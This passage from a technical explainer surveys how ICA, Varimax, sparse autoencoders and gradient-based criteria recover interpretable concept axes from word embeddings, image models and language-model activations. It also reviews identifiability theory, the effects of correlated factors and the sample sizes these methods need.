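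To measure how coherent the axes were, they took the top five words of each axis and added an intruder, such as "hamster" in a list of operating systems. The score is higher when the intruder stands out more. ICA scored 1.57, Varimax 1.26, PCA 1.13 and ZCA, another form of whitening, 1.04. PCA, ZCA and ICA produce whitened coordinates that differ only by a rotation, so the choice of rotation made the axes more coherent here. ICA's lead over Varimax is more surprising, because the two have nearly the same objective on whitened data. One possible reason is that the usual version of FastICA is less sensitive to a few extreme words.

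The result that attracted the most attention came from Yamagiwa and colleagues, who ran ICA separately on the embeddings of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with 50,000 words each. They used translations to pair up the axes only after running ICA. Many English axes had a close counterpart in the other languages, with themes such as first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. PCA's axes matched much less well. The researchers found similar correspondences between word embeddings and the language model BERT, and among five image models. They concluded that the meanings of the axes are nearly universal.

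In their translation test, they looked for the translation of an English word in one of five other languages by comparing coordinates on matched axes. ICA found the right word 19.5% of the time and PCA 0.9%, while a linear map fitted directly to known translations achieved 84.7%. ICA's axes are therefore far more similar across languages than PCA's, but they miss most of what the languages' embeddings have in common.

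Yamagiwa and colleagues also repeated the task after applying a different random linear transformation to each language's embeddings. The score for a rotation fitted to known translations fell from 85.0% to 18.7%, because the transformations had distorted the angles between words. The score for ICA hardly changed, at 18.6%. We should expect this if the data determine the axes, since whitening removes the distortion and the non-Gaussian directions rotate with the embeddings.

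ICA reached 43.3% on a second collection of embeddings, which its makers had already aligned across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues think this alignment probably explains the higher score. Some other difference between the two collections seems likelier, because the alignment was itself a rotation and random linear transformations again made almost no difference to ICA.

FastICA starts from a random point, so two runs on the same embeddings can find different axes. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran it ten times each on English, Japanese and Chinese embeddings and grouped similar axes into 300 clusters per language. Only 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese passed their threshold for reproducibility. They found 47 groups of matching axes across languages, 26 of which included all three. Themes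 such as fishing, religion, film and mathematics recur, but 26 shared axes out of 300 are far from a universal set.

Li and colleagues also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched axes were similar in meaning, and obtained a Fleiss's kappa of 0.364, which they take as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement. But kappa measures how much the raters agreed with one another, not how often they judged the axes similar.

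Researchers now also use ICA to compare whole models. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied 25 text-embedding models. They embedded English sentences and their translations, fitted ICA to all the embeddings, and subtracted the coordinates of each sentence from those of its translation. In some models, most of the difference fell on one or a few axes, as if the model had an axis for language.

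The more concentrated the difference was, the better the model tended to match translations, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 for ten languages. The pattern was weaker for questions and their answers, with correlations from −0.16 to 0.76 depending on the language.

A language axis is an example of a balanced concept. Half of the texts are English, so a coordinate that only separated the two languages would have an excess kurtosis near −2. Varimax would blend it with any axis whose excess kurtosis was below 2, whereas FastICA can find it directly. Myntti and colleagues had to restrict ICA to 32 or 64 axes, because with many more it showed no clear pattern or failed to converge. They attribute this to their small and rather uniform data sets.

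### Fitting ICA to language models

ICA long had a poor reputation as a tool for interpreting large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that early studies found ICA features no more interpretable than SAE features. It also points out that a model's features may not be independent, and that classical ICA assumes there are no more features than embedding dimensions.

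Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that poor software was partly to blame. They want a method that takes less computing and storage than SAEs. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, required about 20 pebibytes of stored data and over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ICA needs no such training, so if it found a useful share of the same structure, researchers could examine many more models and layers.

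They studied three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they recorded the inner embeddings in the residual stream, usually called activations, at one million randomly chosen positions in a varied collection of texts.

Standard FastICA mostly failed. It stops when none of its axes moves by more than a small threshold from one step to the next, and on GPT-2's raw activations only 2 of the 12 layers got that far. Liu and Han made three changes:

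- They divided each activation by its length, so that a few enormous activations could not dominate the fit. This raised the number of layers that converged from 2 to 8.
- They accepted a layer if at least 95% of its axes had settled, and marked the others as unstable. With both changes, 10 layers passed.
- For the layers that still failed, they halved the number of axes until the fit converged.

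Convergence means only that the axes have stopped moving. With the lengths equalised, Liu and Han found that 9 of the 12 layers converged under the strict rule with 1,000 activations and 8 with a million, even though 1,000 points can hardly determine 768 axes reliably.

Dividing by length also changes the problem ICA solves. An activation that is a linear mixture of factors generally stops being one after the division, so Comon's theorem no longer applies exactly. But the division also removes differences in length, which can by themselves give every axis heavy tails, as we saw in the coin-toss cloud.

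Liu and Han then compared the excess kurtosis of the activations along three kinds of direction. In all three models, it was near zero along random directions, clearly higher along the directions of public SAEs, and highest along ICA's axes. The ICA result is expected, because FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. But SAEs are not trained to find such directions, so the higher kurtosis along theirs suggests that the two methods respond to some of the same structure.

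The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, though. Liu and Han projected the activations onto the read-out directions for ICA but onto the decoder directions for SAEs. A decoder direction describes how an activation moves when a feature gets stronger. Unless the features' directions are perpendicular, projecting onto one feature's decoder direction also picks up other features, and this mixing usually brings the coordinate closer to a Gaussian.

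### What the axes respond to

An axis with high kurtosis isn't necessarily meaningful, so Liu and Han had expert annotators inspect 150 converged axes, 50 chosen at random from each model. For each axis, the annotators read the passages that scored highest, proposed a label and then wrote new sentences to test it. They labeled one axis in GPT-2's eleventh layer "gaming language". A sentence about when to fight a dragon scored 21.5 on this axis, while a sentence of the same form about when to leave before dinner scored 0.2.

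Of the 150 axes, 142 received a usable label, and the annotators were highly confident in 127 of those labels. The largest group, with 54 axes, responded to particular words, and another 33 responded to short phrases. Others responded to spelling, sentence structure, the topic of a document or the repetition of something from much earlier in the text. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This expert had seen the original labels, so the check was not blind.

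Liu and Han did not have the annotators in their audit label random directions or PCA axes by the same procedure for comparison, and a patient annotator might have found labels for many of those too. Two studies of SAEs suggest that this concern is serious. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs fitted to the random model scored about as well as those fitted to a trained one.

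Having human annotators test their labels on new sentences is a stricter check than an automated score. The audit also provides some evidence that the non-Gaussianity matters. The annotators could not label eight axes, and six of those had an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2. Only one of the 127 confidently labelled axes had a value that low. We would expect this from the theory, because the data barely determine the position of axes that look Gaussian.

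Another possible reason for the pattern is that axes with high kurtosis are simply easier to describe. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each axis needs. They took passages on which the axis scored highly, kept only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven, and recorded the length at which the axis responded strongly again. Axes with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

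| Label | Model | Excess kurtosis | Average number of tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After" | GPT-2 Small | 298 | 1.0 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 31 | 3.2 |
| Immigration policy discussion | Gemma 2 2B | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| UK civic information | Gemma 2 2B | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Kurtosis depends partly on how rare a concept is, which helps to explain this. A property that is simply present or absent has an excess kurtosis of 298 if it occurs at about one position in 300, a plausible rate for a single common word. A topic or tone continues through whole passages and usually varies by degree, so its axis tends to be closer to Gaussian. Methods that look for high kurtosis are therefore likely to find word detectors most easily. To find out whether a model represents a broad idea, researchers may have to search the axes that the data determine less well.

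### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

If an axis corresponds to a concept, a classifier should be able to recognise the concept from that axis and very few others. Liu and Han tested this with sparse probing. To distinguish world news from other news, for instance, they averaged each coordinate over an article, picked the k coordinates that differed most between the two groups, and trained a linear classifier on those alone. On average over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA did about as well as the public SAEs, and better than PCA and ITDA, another method that takes little compute.

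The comparison with PCA is close to the control that the CLIP experiment lacked. When ICA keeps as many axes as the activations have dimensions, its coordinates contain the same information as PCA's, and after whitening the two differ only by a rotation. ICA's advantage with a few coordinates therefore suggests that its rotation concentrates information about a concept on fewer axes. It is unknown how much worse a random rotation would do. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.69 in sparse probing, against 0.72 for trained ones, but they had 32 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, so the probe had far more directions to choose from than it would with a rotation.

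Liu and Han also test the effect of intervening on the activations. They train a probe for each class, find the coordinates most associated with one class, set them to zero and convert the result back into an activation. Ideally the probe for that class fails and the others are unaffected. ICA did better than the public SAEs when small and medium numbers of coordinates were deleted. With large numbers, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. An SAE has thousands of features, so deleting many of them removes a much smaller share of the activation than deleting the same number of ICA's axes.

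Other researchers have warned that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings, and Liu and Han advise against relying on it alone. They also didn't test PCA on it, so we can't tell from their results whether the rotation was responsible. The partly random SAEs again give reason for caution. Korznikov and colleagues found that they scored 0.73 on a different test of targeted editing, while trained SAEs scored 0.72.

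ICA and SAEs do not find the same directions. Liu and Han compared each ICA axis with the most similar direction in the SAE for the same layer, and most matches were moderate. The axis for "after" had a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest SAE direction, and that SAE feature was also the most active one at the same word. The best match among some 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, so 0.44 is well beyond chance. But some axes had no real counterpart. The SAE direction nearest to an axis for "water" had a cosine of 0.10 with it and was inactive on the passage where the axis scored highest.

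ICA and SAE features also differ in how long they stay active within a sentence. In a sentence about a trip to the bank, a financial ICA axis in GPT-2 rose at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most of the SAE features peaked at one word or a short run of words. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a first look at a layer that takes little compute, rather than as a replacement for SAEs. ICA can return at most 768 axes for a layer of GPT-2, so if the model represents more concepts than that, some must share axes or have none.

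## When concepts depend on one another

In a collection with many photographs of jack-o'-lanterns, which are round and mostly dark, darkness and roundness are correlated. Whitened coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so neither FastICA nor Varimax on whitened coordinates can recover these two correlated factors. More images or a better measure of non-Gaussianity would not help, because no rotation gives the right answer.

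### Two factors with a correlation of 0.5

Take the running example again, with e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. Darkness and roundness still have variance one, but now their correlation is 0.5. Whitening gives

w₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/(3√3) = (z₁ + z₂)/√3 and w₂ = e₁ − e₂ = z₁ − z₂,

and solving for the factors gives

z₁ = (√3w₁ + w₂)/2 and z₂ = (√3w₁ − w₂)/2.

We read off darkness by projecting the whitened embedding onto (√3/2, 1/2), and roundness by projecting it onto (√3/2, −1/2). These vectors are 60 degrees apart, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, the correlation between the factors. In whitened coordinates, the cosine of the angle between two factors' read-out vectors always equals the factors' correlation, so only uncorrelated factors have perpendicular read-out vectors. Perpendicular axes can match one of our two factors exactly, or they can split the error evenly, with each axis 15 degrees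 from its factor's read-out vector. With an even split, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.97 with its own factor and 0.26 with the other. If the factors had a correlation of 0.9, these correlations would be 0.85 and 0.53.

ICA does not aim for an even compromise. Its choice depends on why the factors are correlated. Suppose first that dark scenes tend to contain round things, so that

z₂ = 0.5z₁ + √0.75 u,

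where z₁ and u are independent Laplace variables. The embedding is then an exact linear mixture of z₁ and u, and by Comon's theorem ICA returns those two. One axis measures darkness. The other measures roundness minus the amount that darkness predicts. A very dark image of average roundness, with z = (3, 0), scores −1.7 on it, the same as an image of average darkness that shows something quite angular, with z = (0, −1.5).

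Even the darkness axis is only partly right. Its coordinate measures darkness exactly, but raising that coordinate while holding the other fixed also adds half a unit of roundness for each unit of darkness, so the embedding moves along (2.5, 2) instead of (2, 1). Moving along the other axis changes only roundness, but its coordinate does not measure roundness. No analysis of the embeddings could detect the mistake, because two independent factors with these directions would have produced exactly the same distribution.

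If roundness influences darkness instead, the covariance matrix is the same, but ICA returns roundness and the part of darkness that doesn't depend on roundness.

A shared cause gives a third result. Let z₁ = (a + c)/√2 and z₂ = (b + c)/√2, where a, b and c are independent and c stands for something like Halloween. The correlation is again 0.5. A combination αz₁ + βz₂ has variance α² + αβ + β², which we set to one. If a, b and c are all Laplace, its excess kurtosis is

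¾(α⁴ + β⁴ + (α + β)⁴) = 1.5(α² + αβ + β²)² = 1.5,

whatever α and β are. The kurtosis is therefore the same in every direction, and a search based on it has nothing to go on. If c has heavier tails than a and b, as a rare subject such as Halloween might, the search settles on w₁ and w₂. One axis then measures "dark and round" and the other "darker than it is round".

### Embeddings of fixed length

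Some embeddings can't have independent coordinates, whatever the concepts are. Liu and Han, for example, divided every activation of their language models by its length before fitting ICA, which puts all the points on a sphere. If we fix every coordinate but one, the point can only move along a straight line, which meets the sphere in at most two places. If the coordinates were independent, fixing the others would not restrict the remaining one, so it could have at most two values even when the others vary.

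We can also see this from the squares of the coordinates, which sum to a constant when the axes are perpendicular and pass through the centre. If the coordinates were independent, the variances of their squares would add up to the variance of that constant, which is zero. Each square would then be constant, so a coordinate could vary only by switching sign and could not represent a concept that comes in degrees.

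However, the dependence may be weak in high dimensions. Suppose that embeddings with 512 whitened coordinates all have the same length and an excess kurtosis of 3 along each axis. The squares of two different coordinates have an average covariance of only −5/511, or about −0.01.

### What correlation does to ICA in trained networks

Leemann and colleagues measured the damage using Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors, including the colours of the floor and background and the size, shape and orientation of an object. To correlate two factors, they scaled each to run from 0 to 1 and resampled the images so that the difference between the factors roughly followed a Gaussian with standard deviation s. A small s makes the two factors nearly equal in most images.

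The score, called DCI, comes from training predictors for each factor and measuring how much each coordinate contributes to the predictions. It is 1 if every coordinate helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if every coordinate is equally useful for all of them. Leemann and colleagues fitted the networks and the axes to images with correlated factors but computed the score on images with uncorrelated factors, where a coordinate that mixes two factors is easier to detect.

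One of their networks was a classifier with six-dimensional embeddings. Four two-valued factors determined which of eight classes an image belonged to. When the factors were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.652, compared with 0.343 for PCA and 0.286 for the network's own coordinates. Training had gathered the embeddings into clusters, a strongly non-Gaussian pattern that suits ICA. At s = 0.2, ICA's score fell to 0.311, below PCA's 0.373. It rose to 0.409 at s = 0.1, probably because two nearly identical factors behave like one, leaving three roughly independent factors.

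They also tested four kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. All four add terms to the loss that encourage each coordinate of the vector to represent one factor. The table gives the scores when the colours of the floor and background are correlated.

| Autoencoder | Own axes, uncorrelated | Own axes, s = 0.4 | Own axes, s = 0.2 | ICA, uncorrelated | ICA, s = 0.4 | ICA, s = 0.2 |
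|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.650 | 0.497 | 0.666 | 0.674 | 0.574 | 0.394 |
| FactorVAE | 0.651 | 0.507 | 0.441 | 0.390 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.504 | 0.619 | 0.580 | 0.642 | 0.540 | 0.516 |
| DipVAE | 0.868 | 0.631 | 0.686 | 0.870 | 0.630 | 0.672 |

Averaged over the four models, ICA's score fell from 0.64 without correlation to 0.51 and then 0.44. But in FactorVAE, ICA did much worse than the network's own axes even when the factors were uncorrelated, so correlation is not the only problem. These autoencoders push their embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, which may leave little of the non-Gaussian structure that ICA needs. With two other pairs of correlated factors included, ICA improved on the networks' own axes in only 2 of 12 cases at s = 0.4.

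The embeddings still contained information about the factors. In one autoencoder trained on images with correlated factors, Leemann and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found that each moved the embedding along an almost straight line. Some of these lines were far from perpendicular to one another.

### Correlated concepts in language models

SAEs do not have to return perpendicular axes or uncorrelated coordinates, so the geometric limit on whitening does not apply to them. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAEs handle correlated concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then repeated some sentences so that, for example, positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together more often. They trained several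 kinds of SAE, along with probes that learned from the labels, on embeddings of these sentences from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

For each concept, they found the coordinate that correlated most with it, then averaged these correlations. The probes scored highest until the correlation between the concepts reached 0.9, although their scores began to fall at about 0.5. One kind of SAE is trained on the differences between the embeddings of paired sentences that differ in some concepts. Its score hardly changed even when the two concepts always occurred together, as the theory behind it predicts. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but a classifier typically needed about ten features to recognise a concept as well as it could.

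These scores suggest that correlation is a manageable problem, but steering the models gave a less encouraging result. Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with a concept, set it to five times its maximum, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed. They then divided the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on the other concepts. The average ratio was 0.84 for the best kind of SAE and between 0.25 and 0.67 for the rest, so for every kind, the combined side effects were larger on average than the intended effect.

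Raising the correlation in the SAEs' training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently make this worse, and the ratio rose in four of six comparisons, so the side effects must have some other source. The language models themselves may be one, since the experiment left them unchanged and they learned from ordinary text, where topic and sentiment are surely correlated. Interactions between features do not explain the side effects either, because steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The darkness axis in our example shows how good detection can occur with poor steering. Its coordinate measured darkness perfectly, but moving along it also changed roundness.

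### The dependence that ICA leaves in word embeddings

In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured the dependence that remains after running FastICA on 300-dimensional word embeddings. For each pair of axes, they calculated E[y₁²y₂²], the average over all words of the product of the squared coordinates. This average is 1 for independent axes and was 2 for the coin-toss cloud.

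An axis with the top words "dishes", "sauce" and "fried" scored 1.927 with an axis for beer, but 0.990 with one whose top words were "statesman" and "astronomer". An axis for DNA and proteins scored 2.323 with an axis for acids and hydrogen. Words that belong to both subjects, such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose", contributed most to that score.

Oyama and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to test whether dependent axes are generally related in meaning. For each of 100 axes, they gave the model the axis's top words and two other word lists, one from the axis that depended on it most and one from an axis chosen at random among the least dependent 30%. The model judged the most dependent axis to be closer in meaning in 69% of comparisons and the random one in 27%. When the comparison used the fifth most dependent axis instead, the model judged that axis to be closer 56.5% of the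 time.

So some of the leftover dependence comes from meaning rather than noise. The dependence also suggests that the axes are slightly off. "Ribose" has large positive coordinates on both the DNA axis and the acid axis, with a product of about 61. Whitening forces the average product over all words to be zero, so other words must offset it with negative products. If many words belong to both subjects, the subjects are probably correlated, and ICA's perpendicular axes can't match both.

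### Pairwise mean independence

Some of this dependence is harmless. Suppose that contrast scales all the factors together, as in the pool of high-contrast and low-contrast photographs. Then z_i = τη_i, where the η_i are independent with mean zero and variance one, and τ is a positive number that varies from image to image. An unusually dark object is more likely to be unusually round or unusually angular, but its darkness doesn't indicate which. If τ² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the factors are uncorrelated, but the average of z₁²z₂² is 1.25 instead of the 1 that independence would give.

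In *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) call this a common variance model and note that stock returns often fit it, because their volatility has shared causes. They also give an example from economics, where theory suggests that a shock to demand should not help to predict a shock to supply, but usually does not determine whether large shocks coincide.

*Beyond independent component analysis* turns this weaker requirement into a general assumption. Factors are pairwise mean independent if

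E(z_i | z_j) = E(z_i) for every i ≠ j,

which means that knowing one factor never changes the average of another, although it may change its spread. Independent factors satisfy this, and factors that satisfy it are uncorrelated. The converses are false. A Gaussian variable and its square are uncorrelated, for example, but the variable determines the average of its square completely.

The main theorem is that if e = Dz with an invertible D, and the factors are pairwise mean independent and "sufficiently general", then the data identify the factors up to order, sign and scale. Two factors with variance one are enough to show how this works. Pairwise mean independence makes the averages of z₁³z₂ and z₁z₂³ zero, but it leaves the cross-cumulant c = E[z₁²z₂²] − 1 free. After a rotation by θ, the outputs satisfy

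E[y₁³y₂] = sin θ cos θ (κ₂ sin²θ − κ₁ cos²θ + 3c cos 2θ),

E[y₁y₂³] = sin θ cos θ (κ₂ cos²θ − κ₁ sin²θ − 3c cos 2θ).

Adding the two lines cancels the unknown c and leaves (κ₂ − κ₁) sin θ cos θ. If the excess kurtoses differ, both averages can be zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, so the axes are identifiable. For any number of factors, the paper proves that the fourth-order cumulants determine the axes if and only if all the excess kurtoses are different.

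Pairwise mean independence needs that condition because it is a weaker assumption than independence. In the original running example, darkness and roundness were independent Laplace variables with equal kurtosis, and Comon's theorem identified them. Pairwise mean independence alone cannot identify them, because the blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 satisfy it too. Swapping the two factors leaves their sum unchanged and reverses the sign of their difference, so the average difference is zero for every value of the sum. A similar argument shows that the average sum is zero for every value of the difference. The paper gives the example of a uniform square rotated by 45 degrees.

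If at most one factor has zero skewness, the third-order cumulants alone determine the axes, even when all the kurtoses are equal. Mesters and Zwiernik had already proved this for common variance models. The result could apply to concepts that are absent from most images and strong in a few, since their distributions are skewed.

The assumption can't be weakened much further. If just one condition fails, so that the average of z₂ depends on z₁, the cumulants of any single order generally no longer determine D. *Beyond independent component analysis* gives an exception in which z₁ is Gaussian and z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2. Although z₁ completely determines z₂, the axes are still identifiable because the necessary fourth-order averages are zero and the excess kurtoses are 0 and 12.

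The paper also proposes an algorithm that whitens the data and then searches for the rotation that brings the averages E[y_i y_j³] closest to zero. In simulations with two dependent factors and a million samples, FastICA and two other ICA methods found the right axes only when the dependence was fairly mild, whereas the new algorithm found them at every level of dependence tested. But the number of random starts it needed grew about tenfold with each additional factor, and with 25 starts it failed with five or more factors. Embeddings with 512 coordinates are far too large for it, because the search would need too many starts and there are about 2.9 billion distinct fourth-order cumulants.

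None of this helps with the jack-o'-lanterns either, because pairwise mean independent factors are uncorrelated. The algorithm can handle varying contrast, but it starts by whitening the data, so it can't return two factors with a correlation of 0.5.

### Factors that change different parts of the image

Leemann and colleagues use the effect of each factor on the image, and make no assumption about how the factors are distributed. In an image with four pixels, for example, the brightness of the background, z₁, might set pixels 1 and 2, and the brightness of the object, z₂, might set pixels 3 and 4. If the embedding is e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ + 2z₂, a small change to any pixel changes both coordinates. But the combination (2e₁ − e₂)/3 responds only to pixels 1 and 2, and (2e₂ − e₁)/3 only to pixels 3 and 4. Except for rescaled versions of these two, any other pair of combinations responds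 to overlapping sets of pixels. So an analyst who can compute the network's gradients can find the factors, even if their correlation is 0.9.

The general theorem has two premises:

- The process that generates the images has disjoint mechanisms. In every image, small changes to different factors change non-overlapping sets of pixels, though the sets may vary from image to image.
- The encoder is faithful. It satisfies e = Dz with a D of full rank, and it ignores any small change to the image that no change in the factors could have caused.

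If both hold, and a full-rank matrix M produces coordinates whose gradients cover non-overlapping sets of pixels in at least one image, then Me = PSz. The proof uses the same reasoning as the four-pixel example. For a faithful encoder, the gradient of each true factor covers exactly the pixels that the factor changes, so the gradient of a coordinate that mixes two factors covers the pixels of both. Because M has full rank, some other coordinate must also use at least one of those factors, and the two gradients overlap.

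Faithfulness is a strong premise, because a loss that depends only on the embeddings of real images can't guarantee it. In the example, pixels 1 and 2 always have the same value, so a network could add the difference between them to its measure of the object's brightness without changing the embedding of any real image. But the gradient would then cover the background as well, and the method would fail. Leemann and colleagues expect encoders to be "lazy" and avoid such additions. In support, they point out that gradients tend to highlight the relevant parts of an image, though with a lot of noise.

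Disjoint mechanisms are also a strict requirement. Darkness and roundness do not meet it, because darkening a photograph changes the pixels along the object's outline, and so does rounding the object. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* proposes the weaker condition that the effects of different factors are orthogonal, which means that multiplying two effects pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero. Suppose darkening lowers every pixel by the same amount, while rounding the object brightens some pixels as much as it darkens others. The products then cancel, even though the two effects share pixels.

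Orthogonal gradients in one image do not determine the concepts, for the same reason that whitening does not. In the four-pixel example, the true gradients are proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), but their sum and difference, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), are also orthogonal. Leemann and colleagues therefore compare two images. They prove that Me = PSz if the encoder is faithful, the factors have orthogonal effects, M makes the gradients orthogonal in both images, and the squared length of the gradient changes from one image to the other by a different ratio for each coordinate. The unequal ratios make the directions unique, as unequal variances do in PCA.

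Tests on two artificial datasets confirm the theorems. In FourBars, three bars vary from black to white and a fourth moves up and down. The factors affect separate pixels, but their gradients all have the same length, so only the disjointness criterion should work. In ColorBar, a single bar changes in colour, width and vertical position. These effects overlap but are orthogonal, so only the orthogonality criterion should work. Both predictions were right, and disjointness achieved a perfect DCI score on FourBars. However, Leemann and colleagues calculated the encoders from formulas, so the tests do not establish whether trained networks are faithful.

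For trained networks, they searched for the M that came closest to meeting each criterion. On Shapes3D with s = 0.4, the disjointness criterion scored best in 11 of 12 cases, up to 29% above the autoencoder's own axes. With floor and background as the correlated pair, its average score over the four autoencoders was 0.63 without correlation, 0.64 at s = 0.4 and 0.63 at s = 0.2. ICA's average fell from 0.64 to 0.44 over the same range. The disjointness criterion also beat the one autoencoder they tested with Gaussian factors, until the correlation rose above 0.85.

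The results on the classifier's embeddings are less convincing. At s = 0.2, disjointness scored 0.392, hardly better than PCA's 0.373. With uncorrelated factors, it scored 0.369, against 0.652 for ICA. The better choice depends on whether the factors are correlated, which an analyst who is still looking for them usually won't know.

Orthogonality did worse than disjointness in most of these experiments, although more images should satisfy it. It may be harder to optimise. When Leemann and colleagues added noise to the gradients on a version of FourBars that both criteria could solve, orthogonality lost slightly more accuracy than disjointness.

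On photographs of a moving robot arm, the autoencoders' own axes beat the disjointness criterion in 7 of 12 cases, and no method scored above 0.39. The autoencoders reconstructed the arm only as a blur, so the embeddings probably lacked much of the information.

The largest test used a ResNet50 classifier of 200 bird species, with 512-dimensional embeddings. The true factors are unknown, so Leemann and colleagues matched each of 30 axes to the most similar of 312 labelled attributes, such as wing colour. The top axis from the disjointness criterion ran from black birds to white ones. The average rank correlation with the best-matching attribute was 0.56 for disjointness, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA. ConceptSHAP, an older method without an identifiability guarantee, reached 0.55.

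Both criteria are also difficult to apply to text, because they depend on how the embedding responds to a tiny change in the input, and a word can't change by a tiny amount. An analyst could instead take gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the words, but would then need a reason to think that concepts such as sentiment and topic affect those vectors in disjoint or orthogonal ways.

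## Slight violations and limited samples

Comon's theorem and the Varimax theorem assume exactly independent factors, an exactly linear map from factors to embeddings and, in effect, unlimited data. An analyst may have 50,000 photographs whose factors are at best roughly independent. The theorems help this analyst only if the axes come out nearly correct when the assumptions nearly hold and the sample is large.

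### How many images Varimax needs

Rungang Han and Anru Zhang, in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study an easy case. The K factors are independent, with variance one, the same positive excess kurtosis κ, and tails that fall off about as fast as a Gaussian's, which excludes even the Laplace distribution. The analyst sees the factors without noise, after an unknown rotation. Han and Zhang prove that, for a fixed κ, Varimax recovers the rotation if the number of images n is well above K² log² n. They also state that it fails if n is below the order of K².

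It fails because it overfits a few images. After whitening, the squared length of an embedding is K on average, so in 512 dimensions a typical embedding has a length of about 23 and a coordinate of around 1 in size on most axes. But if we point an axis straight at the embedding, its coordinate there is its full length, and the fourth power of that is 512², or about 262,000. Among 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, this one image adds 5.2 to the average fourth power on the axis, which is more than the excess kurtosis of a genuine Laplace factor, 3.

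Varimax needs a full set of perpendicular axes, but random vectors in high dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. In Han and Zhang's proof, the first axis points at the first image, the second points along the part of the second image that is perpendicular to the first axis, and so on through K/2 images. If we continue through K images, the squared lengths of these parts are roughly K, K − 1, K − 2 and so on down to 1. The fourth powers of the lengths add up to about K³/3, which raises the average fourth power by K²/(3n) per axis. The true axes gain κ per axis. The overfitted axes therefore score higher than the true ones whenever n is below about K²/(3κ), even though they are unrelated to the factors.

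This comparison doesn't quite prove that Varimax fails, because rotations close to the true one can also gain from overfitting. Han and Zhang's bound on that gain grows with log² n, so the last step of their proof requires n below K²/log² n rather than K².

The table gives these orders of magnitude for 50, 512 and 2,304 axes. Zhao and colleagues kept 50 axes for their Waterbirds experiment, a CLIP embedding has 512 coordinates, and an activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304. The last column lists the solution of n = K² log² n, with κ and the unknown constant both set to 1.

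| Factors K | K² | Sample size at which n = K² log² n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 420,000 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 88 million |
| 2,304 | 5.3 million | 2.5 billion |

Nobody knows the constants, so the true thresholds could be many times higher or lower. Real concepts also differ from these idealised factors. Rare concepts, with an excess kurtosis in the hundreds, should be detectable in smaller samples, but noise and a few extreme embeddings make recovery harder. Still, 50,000 photographs seem far more adequate for recovering 50 axes than 512.

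The same arithmetic applies to Liu and Han's language-model experiments. With a million activations in 2,304 dimensions, an axis that points at a single activation gains 5.3 in kurtosis. If they fitted all 2,304 axes, the excess kurtosis of 6.3 on Gemma's "immigration policy discussion" axis is weak evidence on its own. Annotators could test such labels on new sentences, which is much better evidence. Overfitting may also explain why FastICA converged about as often on 1,000 activations of GPT-2 as on a million, since an axis that points at one activation is a stable stopping point for the search.

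An analyst can guard against this by reducing the number of dimensions before rotating. With 50 dimensions and 50,000 images, a single typical image adds only 0.05 to the kurtosis. The analyst can also fit the axes on half of the images and measure the kurtosis on the rest, where an axis that merely points at one image loses the extra kurtosis that image gave it.

Factors that are close to Gaussian need more data. Han and Zhang's sufficient sample size is of the order of

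K² log² n / κ or K log n / κ²,

whichever is larger. The κ² appears because the sampling error of an average shrinks only with the square root of n, so detecting half the excess kurtosis takes four times as many images. This second expression is the larger one only when κ is below 1/(K log n). Han and Zhang don't know whether less data would do.

### What deflation Varimax improves

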